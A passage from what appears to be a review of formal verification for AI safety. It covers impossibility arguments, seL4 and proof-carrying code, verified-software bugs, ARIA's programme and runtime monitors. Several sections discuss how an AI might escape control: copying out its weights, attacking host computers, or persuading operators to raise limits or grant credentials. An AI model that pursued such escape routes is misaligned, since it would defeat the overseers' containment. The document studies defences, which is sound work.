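Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues for a broader limit that does not depend on Rice's theorem. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checks it. That checker could be mistaken, so something else has to check it, and so on without end. The last checker is usually a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. More checking makes a mistake less likely but never rules it out. Yampolskiy notes that an AI can itself serve as a verifier, and concludes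 that AI is unverifiable too.

The regress means only that certainty is unavailable. It applies equally to a pocket calculator or the sorting routine at the start of the report, and people still have good reason to rely on both. In the sum for the water treatment plant, the proof checker and the hardware together contributed 0.1%, and Yampolskiy's argument implies that this figure can never be exactly zero. He accepts that probabilistic methods should provide as much assurance as people are willing to devote resources to, which is close to what advocates of guaranteed safe AI want.

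He also proposes that capability and control trade off against each other, with more intelligent systems being harder to predict, control or verify. This may well be true in practice, but he offers no proof. In support he quotes Gerwin Klein, who worked on verifying the seL4 kernel, as saying that one cannot verify a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, because nobody knows what it will do. But a proof can rule out one kind of behaviour without predicting the rest. For example, one can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves even if its author cannot predict which ones it will choose.

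### Gumbau Mezquita's three barriers

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines several classical theorems to argue that no method can verify the safety of a general AI infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. The argument for a fixed system, one that does not rewrite itself, has three steps.

1. If the system can compute anything computable and may receive any input, Rice's theorem rules out a general decision procedure.
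2. If engineers instead try to prove safety in a formal theory, that theory has to include Peano Arithmetic in order to describe such a system. By Gödel's theorem it is then incomplete, so some true safety statements have no proof in it.
3. If they restrict attention to finite computers, they run into a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure.

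Trakhtenbrot's theorem is another form of the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of M running and then halting. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. No procedure can list all the programs that never halt.

Each step again concerns a method that has to work in all cases. Gödel's theorem does not show that the statement an engineer cares about is unprovable, and it does not invalidate the sorting proof. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no single method can prove every true statement about all finite structures, but people often prove particular ones. The sorting proof, for example, covers lists of every finite length.

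Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether a single, fixed finite system is safe, but he adds that it can take impossibly long. Some specifications lead to problems at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, which holds if those problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. For safety, though, completeness is the property to give up, because a sound and fast verifier that rejects some safe systems is still useful if people can build a system that it accepts. He also argues that self-modifying systems face the same barriers at every step.

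### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A different kind of argument compares an AI verifier with the people who use it. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
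- It reasons at a human level, meaning that whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it.

The result is about false statements, but the first version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), called the first property "safe," which made the result sound as if it were about harm.

Let A be a system that examines programs and says whether they halt on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which takes another program P and a step-by-step record T:

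```
G(P, T):
  if T is a valid record of A concluding that P always halts:
      run P on (P, T) and return a different answer
  otherwise:
      return 0
```

If A is accurate, G always halts, because checking the record takes finite time and G runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts. But A can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, there would be a record T of that conclusion. Given the input (G, T), G would run itself on the same input and then return a different answer from its own, which is impossible. So people who trust A can prove in a few lines that G always halts, while A has to answer "don't know".

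They prove a similar result for a system that checks whether programs enter harmful states. Setting a time limit does not remove the problem. For any limit of T steps, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but A cannot conclude this without running for nearly T steps itself.

The proofs are correct, but their definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that a system fails it by missing a single problem. The people in the argument also have an advantage that has little to do with reasoning ability. They prove that if A is accurate, then G always halts, which an AI could also prove. They then add the premise that A is accurate, so they are working in a stronger theory, much as PA with the axiom Con(PA) is stronger than PA. If they trust A only because it has done well in tests, their belief that G always halts is no better supported than that evidence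 allows.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The loss seems small for a safety verifier, because it can reject programs built around its own code. The example also shows that a program one verifier cannot approve may have a very short proof of safety under slightly stronger assumptions.

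### Hasan's argument from complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit on verification that would apply even to single actions of an AI. Hasan encodes each case as a string x containing an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a long random string has high complexity and a string of a million zeros has low complexity.

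Hasan's theorem concerns any theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For every large enough n, such a theory proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the theory proves such a statement for a very large n. A program could go through all the theory's proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement for that n, and print the x it mentions. The program needs only the rules of the theory and n, and writing down n takes few bits. If the rules take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is only slightly longer than 10,000 bits. But it prints an x that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

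Hasan's corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity, does not follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that the theory cannot prove "x complies and x is complex", but a safety verifier only has to prove "x complies". The proof never uses the policy, and it still works if we delete P(x) and keep only the claim about complexity.

The corollary is false in general. One counterexample is the policy that the output must equal the input. A program can check any case by comparing the two strings bit by bit, and any theory with basic arithmetic can prove the result. This works even for a random input of a billion bits, although the theory cannot prove that the input is random. Hasan assumes that compliant cases make up at least a fixed share of all strings of certain lengths, and this policy is too strict to meet that assumption. But the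 policy "the first bit of the output is 0" can meet it, since half of all outputs comply, and is even easier to check.

The corollary would also undermine Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output. Someone has to check these proofs in some fixed theory, and by his definition a verifier certifies a case exactly when such a proof exists. If the corollary were true for every policy, many compliant outputs could have no proof to attach. For some policies, every sound verifier does miss some compliant cases, although another verifier could certify any one of them. One example is when the output is a program that must never open the safe. These misses result from the halting problem, not from the complexity of the string.

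### Designing systems for proof

The valid results in this section show that for every method there is some program on which it fails. They do not show that some program defeats every method, let alone that the program an engineer has just written is a difficult one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

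Omohundro, whose plan for provably safe systems the previous section described, makes the same point about engineering. When people tell him, as they often do, that the halting problem makes general software impossible to verify, he replies that nobody needs to verify general software, because engineers can design their systems so that a proof is possible. *Design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that if Rice's theorem ruled out verified AI, it would also seem to rule out writing any useful software. Programmers work out why a program will do what they want while they are writing it, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and then asking what it does.

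Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, so they assumed that a superintelligence might run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable one would not need to run them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the mathematical step, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide that a machine is contained or moral.

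CSER's answer is right in principle but has become harder to apply since 2021, because many AI agents now routinely write and run code, and forbidding this would make them much less useful. A better option is to let an agent write any code but run only code that comes with a proof, which brings us back to Pérez-Acle's list.

The reply from design is also limited, because developers train large neural networks instead of writing them line by line, and so have no explanation of why a network works that they could turn into a proof. Advocates therefore have to show that people can build sufficiently capable systems in a form that allows proofs, which Rice's theorem does not rule out.

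Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies a given "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output. They propose instead that developers build AI systems from components with proved properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. The first property they want is that the system always halts. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications.

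If the input has L bits, one can then in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge. For a 100-character message at 8 bits per character, that is more than 10²⁴⁰ inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a design that needs less computation, in which the judge examines each output while the system is running and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one, so every output that leaves the system has the judge's approval.

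Loops can destroy the guarantee because they might never end. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it generates a marker that ends the answer, and it might never generate one. Developers solve this by limiting the number of steps. But an agent calls the model repeatedly, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, that this outer loop also needs a limit. They want the limit to be small enough for people to analyse the system in practice, and they stress that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee it.

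Gumbau Mezquita objects that this gives a guarantee for only one finite system at a time, not for all possible finite systems. That is true, but a developer deploying one system needs a guarantee only for that system, and can repeat the work for the next. Computing time is a more serious problem, since Pérez-Acle's result on time limits means that for some systems that always halt, no check that is always right is much faster than running them.

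The design with a judge avoids most of this burden because it checks only the outputs the system actually produces, but it then depends entirely on the judge. If the judge approves outputs one at a time, an agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as ordering chemicals from ten different suppliers. To catch this, the judge would need to evaluate the whole sequence and its effects outside the computer.

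## The case for verifying the software around an AI

A verifier needs a model of the world outside the computer to judge an AI's plans as a whole. Some security researchers instead want engineers to verify the operating systems, compilers, cryptography and access controls around the AI, so that certain actions are impossible whatever it tries to do. Nobody would then have to predict the AI's behaviour, and the specifications could refer to files and network connections instead of harm.

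*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests, for example, verified network equipment that limits how much data an AI agent can upload. If a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, take up a terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying them out over the network would take about 1,000 days. The limit is a prohibition in the sense used earlier, and it applies equally to a human thief and to an AI trying to copy itself.

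Gekker and colleagues expect agents to become so numerous and fast that people can watch only a small part of what they do. An agent might also attack the computers it runs on, because it has goals its developers did not intend or because someone tampered with its training data. Their list of projects also includes audit logs proved to be complete, and limits on how fast agents that share a machine can pass information to each other.

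### Proof-carrying code

An operating system sometimes has to run code from an untrusted source, which could be an AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) worked out how to do this safely with proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro later made part of their plan. Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application wants. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, but a faulty program there can crash the whole machine.

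The method has five steps:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It might let a filter read the packet but no other memory.
2. The filter's author goes through the compiled program and derives a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula, usually with a theorem prover, and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The kernel derives the formula again from the program it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
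5. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

Suppose a filter rejects every packet shorter than 14 bytes and otherwise reads byte 12, counting from 0. For a packet of n bytes, the formula is "if n ≥ 14, then 12 < n", which is easy to prove. If an attacker changes the 12 to 40, the kernel derives "if n ≥ 14, then 40 < n" in step 4. This is false for a 20-byte packet, so it has no valid proof and the kernel rejects the program. If an attacker changes the program and the proof still proves the formula the kernel derives, the new program is also safe, so Necula and Lee's method needs no cryptography and no outside party to vouch for the code.

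Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters that used any of three rival safety methods. Finding a proof took longer, at 5 to 10 seconds per filter (Lee, 1996), and the programmer occasionally had to supply a fact about arithmetic. Proof-carrying code leaves this search to the program's author, who can use as much time or computing power as the program justifies, whereas the eBPF verifier in Linux has to find its own argument that a program is safe.

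Packet filters are tiny, and their policy is simple. The method also relies on the rest of the kernel being secure, since an attacker who finds a flaw there can bypass the proof check.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The microkernel seL4, which Paulson cited against Fetzer, was built to remove that weakness. It contains only the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described its behaviour at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed specification that includes the data structures, and the C code. They then proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows. This implies that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, even if a malicious program sends it carefully constructed requests.

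The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 of them, and the other 1,200 start the machine. The proof itself is about 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and methods that others could reuse. Much of the rest went into invariants, which are facts that every operation has to preserve. For example, a stored reference must always point to an object of the right kind.

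Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and a move to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. However, changing a verified kernel can take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke many existing invariants.

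Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the proofs to the compiled program, which removes the compiler from the trusted base on some processors. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls. The remaining assumptions are public. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
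|---|---|
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct | A slip in the code that enters or leaves the kernel |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel in the right state | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| The hardware behaves as the model describes | Overheating, tampering or a cosmic ray that flips a bit |
| Other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | A faulty driver for a device with direct access to memory |
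| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | A program infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

The developers say that the last assumption is false, so the proof of confidentiality does not cover timing leaks. The assumption about other devices matters a great deal for AI, because large models run on graphics processors and similar chips, which can access memory directly. Someone would have to verify the chips' drivers, which are far larger than seL4, or use other hardware to restrict the memory the chips can reach. The proofs also depend on the consistency of the logic and on the proof checker, which the developers consider much less likely to cause problems.

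Users can also overestimate how much of their system is verified. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that some configurations of seL4 have no proof, and that a system built on a verified kernel is not itself verified.

### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid professional hackers to attack vehicles running software of this kind (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The hackers first had six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and could take over a small quadcopter in mid-flight and crash its operator's computer.

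Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software using tools that rule out common memory errors, and proved that it ignores any message without the right credentials. The hackers got another six weeks and full access to the new code, but did not break in.

The next trial also included a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. On both aircraft, seL4 separated the critical software from a Linux system, which on the quadcopter ran an unverified camera application. This time the hackers began with full administrator rights inside Linux. After six weeks, they could not break out of Linux or disturb the rest of the aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside Linux while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

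The hackers inside Linux were in a similar position to an untrusted AI on a server, so their failure to break out is good evidence that verified isolation can work. But the rules excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct, and a very capable AI might find something in six months that people missed in six weeks. The camera software was also easier to isolate because the aircraft could fly without it. An AI agent needs access to important things, such as a company's code or email, to do useful work, and isolation doesn't stop it from misusing that access.

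Fisher and colleagues do not expect anyone to verify all software fully. They recommend starting with components that protect many others, such as kernels, compilers, file systems and cryptographic routines.

### Where verified software still fails

Researchers have looked hard for bugs in verified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

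One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Six of its errors came from an early stage that the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more errors came from its model of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Yang and colleagues designed their tests to stress the stages that optimise programs. After six years of processor time, they had found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stages that made it produce wrong code. They had found 124 bugs in the optimisation stages of two popular compilers, GCC and LLVM.

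*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The study found 16 bugs: 11 in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. One system assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Another assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, so a late duplicate could overwrite newer data. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

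A more recent test targeted lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib written by ten AI agents. The agents had also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked lean-zip in April 2026. This agent received the code without its proofs or documentation, so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up. It ran the program 105.8 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code.

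It did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read a vast amount of data into a 23-byte space. Bloch found the same kind of mistake in binary search. The agent also found a denial-of-service bug in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could specify a data size of several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory.

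In all three studies, the faults were outside the proofs, in unverified code, tools or assumptions about the environment. Lean-zip is the weakest evidence of the three for the value of proof, because Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs without proofs, and tests of this kind mainly detect crashes, not wrong answers. The compiler study is much stronger evidence, since it looked for wrong answers and found many in the same stages of other compilers.

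The pattern is useful to both testers and attackers because they can concentrate on a small amount of code. The faulty parts of the distributed systems typically had only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit that tested just those parts caught 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The falling cost of proof

The proof specific to the seL4 operating-system kernel took five times as much work as developing the kernel itself. Few developers would do that much work, and few people are trained to write such proofs. AI has quickly made these proofs easier to write. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

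By 2026 a much larger proof needed much less supervision. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a joint effort to formalize the proof, which they expected to take years. The agents' version has 13 million lines of Lean, about 65 times as many as the original seL4 proof, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People occasionally set priorities but, according to Anthropic, wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

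The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of which statements depended on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next.

The Fermat proof shows that a proof's length is no longer the obstacle it was for seL4. It is less informative about software, because the agents had a human proof to follow and a new program doesn't come with one, though lean-zip shows that agents can write a modest program and its proof together. The statement to be proved is also much longer for software. Fermat's theorem takes one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, while the abstract specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines that someone has to get right. And proofs that are easy to produce help only if the checker rejects bad ones, which Lean did not always do.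 In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits exploited a bug to get Lean to accept a bogus proof of the same theorem.

Making proofs easier to produce should help most with maintenance. If agents can repair a proof overnight, developers no longer need to abandon verification over a change that once took a person-year to re-verify.

### ARIA's change of course

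Proofs are becoming easier to produce, and this has already changed one large research programme. Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its aim was to show that critical industries could use advanced AI if a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a world model. Part of the budget was for a team to train specialised AI to do the modelling and proving.

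In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary skills, so the programme would do more good by building better tools for them to use. For a first demonstration, he favoured a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. He cited the DARPA trials as proof that the approach could work, and said that feedback comes faster in information technology than in other fields.

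Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, after taking over as programme director. ARIA had set aside £18 million for training AI models. It moved that money to tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. Ammann gave the speed of AI progress as one reason for the change. Another was that timely international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient.

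Neither reason implies that the gatekeeper plan was technically wrong. The programme still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where proofs need models of the physical world, but it now starts with software, where specifications are easier to write and attacks are already a problem. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will increasingly need to trust the specifications and assumptions instead, and the programme is funding tools to help people inspect them. The plan also assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without being trusted blindly, though Ammann acknowledges that their contribution still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

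### Acting through what nobody verified

Critics object that a dangerous AI can act through whatever nobody has verified. Gekker and colleagues themselves mention that an AI could do this without exploiting any bug, by using a developer's credentials or persuading people to grant access. If an AI persuades an operator to raise the upload limit, the verified equipment will correctly enforce the new limit. An AI can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. With a limit of a gigabyte a day, uploading a terabyte of weights would take years, but the limit would not stop an AI from sending instructions for making a poison, which fit in a few kilobytes.

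Gekker and colleagues reply that securing only the parts that people can specify formally still leaves an AI with far fewer ways to attack. A proof does this more thoroughly than fixing bugs one at a time. The seL4 proofs, for instance, rule out every buffer overflow in the verified code, including those nobody has thought of. This advantage grows as AI gets better at finding bugs, because an attacker with enough computing power can keep searching for flaws that earlier fixes missed.

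Closing one route by verifying software prevents an attack only if no other route would have worked. A verified kernel adds little if a single, easily deceived administrator can lift every restriction. If lifting a restriction takes the approval of several careful people, software flaws may be the AI's easiest way out, and removing them could make a large difference. Verification also lets defenders stop watching for attacks that a proof excludes and pay more attention to the people and credentials it does not cover.

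The reply therefore seems right about theft, sabotage and escape, which usually require an AI to get past some technical barrier. It is much weaker for harm an AI does through its ordinary work, such as bad medical advice or a bridge design with a hidden flaw, because even a perfectly secure computer would not block these.

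## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

Engineers need a mathematical model of steel, wind and traffic to prove that a bridge design has no hidden flaw, and the proof holds for the real bridge only if the model is accurate enough. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build models good enough to make the guarantees useful.

### The sceptics' objections

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs about AI in the physical world would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of that world. One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. A defective transistor could still have made the software fail. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes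 and answers Dickson's essay.

Dickson also argued that a proof about the future needs detailed data about the present, which nobody can collect for something as complicated as a human body. A model's errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts, and Dickson expected guarantees to hold for short periods at best. Even with a good proof, a buyer would have trouble checking whether the physical machine, including its wires and transistors, matches the one described in the proof.

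Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that dividing the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, wants formal verification to be one safety method among several. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't happen.

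Hatfield-Dodds was especially doubtful about machines that prove a DNA sequence safe before making it, since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Omohundro replied that his plan with Tegmark doesn't require such a proof. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much easier to prove, but it leaves the biological question to the board, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved. The change may still be an improvement, because biologists can review a list of sequences without understanding the machine.

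### Covering every real behaviour

Nora Ammann, who wrote the reply to these critiques before taking over ARIA's programme, answered that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, which leaves out nothing the real system can do. If everything it allows is safe, so is the real system:

real behaviour ⊆ modelled behaviour ⊆ safe behaviour.

A proof can establish that all modelled behaviour is safe, but showing that the model includes all real behaviour takes evidence about the world.

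Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. With a constant deceleration a, it stops in v²/(2a) metres. If the model fixes a at 5 m/s², the car stops in 40 m, and a controller that brakes 45 m from the obstacle is provably safe in that model. If the road is wet and allows only 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m and crashes. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about deceleration is false on the wet road.

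Now suppose the model allows any deceleration from 3 to 8 m/s². The controller has to plan for the worst case and start braking at least 67 m away. On a dry road, where the car might stop in 25 m, most of that distance is wasted, but the guarantee holds on both wet and dry roads.

The same method reduces the need for exact data about the present. If the speedometer may be wrong by 1 m/s, the model allows speeds up to 21 m/s and the distance grows to 73.5 m.

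Modellers can also express ignorance about probabilities. Suppose the car brakes 50 m from the obstacle, which is enough if the deceleration is at least 4 m/s². Treating all values from 3 to 8 m/s² as equally likely gives a 20% chance of a crash, but that figure is baseless if nobody knows how often the road is slippery. Imprecise probability uses every distribution that fits the evidence. If the evidence is only that the deceleration lies between 3 and 8 m/s², the chance of a crash could be anything from 0 to 100%. If measurements show that at least 99% of stops achieve 4 m/s² or more, the chance is at most 1%, whatever the rest of the distribution.

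A model that allows for too many possibilities makes the system useless. On ice that limits braking to 0.5 m/s², the car needs 400 m to stop, and a controller that always had to allow for ice could hardly drive in a city. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". This seems too harsh for braking distances but closer to the truth for people. Another commenter asked how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. Ammann had proposed requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one, so that the AI could choose only whether to give it, and that choice would convey at most one bit of information. A third commenter thought this assumed that people can't be manipulated with fewer than N bits, and conceded that nobody knows a good value for N.

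The car's figure of 3 m/s² also needs support from outside the proof. Engineers can test the car's braking on wet roads, but these tests, like the self-driving car's million miles, are evidence only about similar conditions. They provide little evidence about worn tyres or spilled oil if they included neither.

Good predictions don't show that a model covers everything either. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest part to model, with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified limit on its error. The robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but a guarantee requires a stronger claim.

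### Backup controllers

Conditions can change after testing, so engineers also check systems while they run. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system needed only the state of the aircraft and a manoeuvre that would save it, not a model of the pilot, so it could protect an aircraft from an AI's mistakes in the same way.

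Such a system has to act before anything has gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour is two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The system should therefore check whether the car can still stop.

The simplex architecture, from the 1990s, is built around this check. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A decision module hands control to a simpler baseline controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance and can leave the advanced controller unverified (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017).

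Certifying a baseline controller can be difficult as well. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking each backup plan while the system runs. Every step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends it to a full plan, such as "do this, then brake until the car has stopped".
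3. The decision module uses a model to work out every state the plan could lead to. If all of them are safe, even if the system repeats the last command forever, the module stores this plan in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, whatever the two controllers propose. This follows by induction, because the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the system carries out one command, and the decision module only replaces a safe plan with another safe one. In a simulation where 15 F-16s crossed a circle, two collided when neural networks steered them directly. With the decision module, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

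Suppose the car's module checks ten times a second and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Before the next check, the car could cover 2 m and reach 20.2 m/s. It would then need 68 m to stop, braking at 3 m/s², so the module has to step in at about 70 m. With only one check per second, it would have to step in at about 102 m.

This partly answers Dickson's objection about short periods. Ammann points out that engineers need to verify the advanced controller only a couple of steps ahead, provided the baseline controller can recover from wherever the system ends up. But the baseline controller must then keep the system safe indefinitely. That is easy for a car that can pull over and stop. For aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles until a person intervenes, which works only until the fuel runs out. Shutting down a power grid can itself be dangerous, and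 no baseline controller can undo the publication of a recipe for a pathogen.

The safety theorem also assumes that the decision module's model is accurate. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this too demanding, since ordinary control theory assumes it too. But if the road allows braking at only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop, and it will crash while following a plan that is safe according to the model.

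### Checking the model while the system runs

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out how to check whether a running system still behaves as its model allows. Their main example is a water tank. A controller sets the flow f into the tank, from −1 (draining) to 1 litre per second, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. If the tank holds m litres and now contains x, the controller must obey the rule

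f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

At most f × ε litres can then flow in before the next decision, which is no more than the remaining space, so the tank never overflows. If a 100-litre tank contains 99.5 litres and the controller decides once a second, the highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second.

This proves that the model is safe, but the real controller may break the rule and a real valve may stick. An alarm for an overflowing tank would come too late. ModelPlex instead derives three kinds of monitor from the model:

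| Monitor | What it checks | Example, with 99.5 litres in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the model allows the command | A command of 0.7 litres per second breaks the rule, so a safe default replaces it |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change since the last reading | The tank held 99 litres a second ago and the inflow was 0.2, so it should now hold 99.2; extra water is getting in |
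| Prediction monitor | Whether the tank will stay safe until the next check if the real flow differs from the command by up to a stated amount | A command of 0.45 obeys the rule, but if the real inflow can be 0.1 higher, the tank could overflow |

If a check fails, a fail-safe action takes over, such as draining the tank. ModelPlex generates the conditions automatically, with a proof that the model allows any step that passes the model monitor. The safety proof then applies to what the real system has just done. The conditions are simple arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate them quickly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine, and tried the result on ordinary commercial robots. Safety then still depends on how well the model describes the physical surroundings, and the monitors check this as the robot moves.

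The guarantee still has several conditions:

- The sensor's error has a known limit. If the level sensor may be wrong by 0.2 litres, a reading of 99.5 could mean 99.7, and the highest permitted inflow falls to 0.3 litres per second.
- Between checks, the real system departs from the model by no more than a stated amount.
- The checks happen on time.
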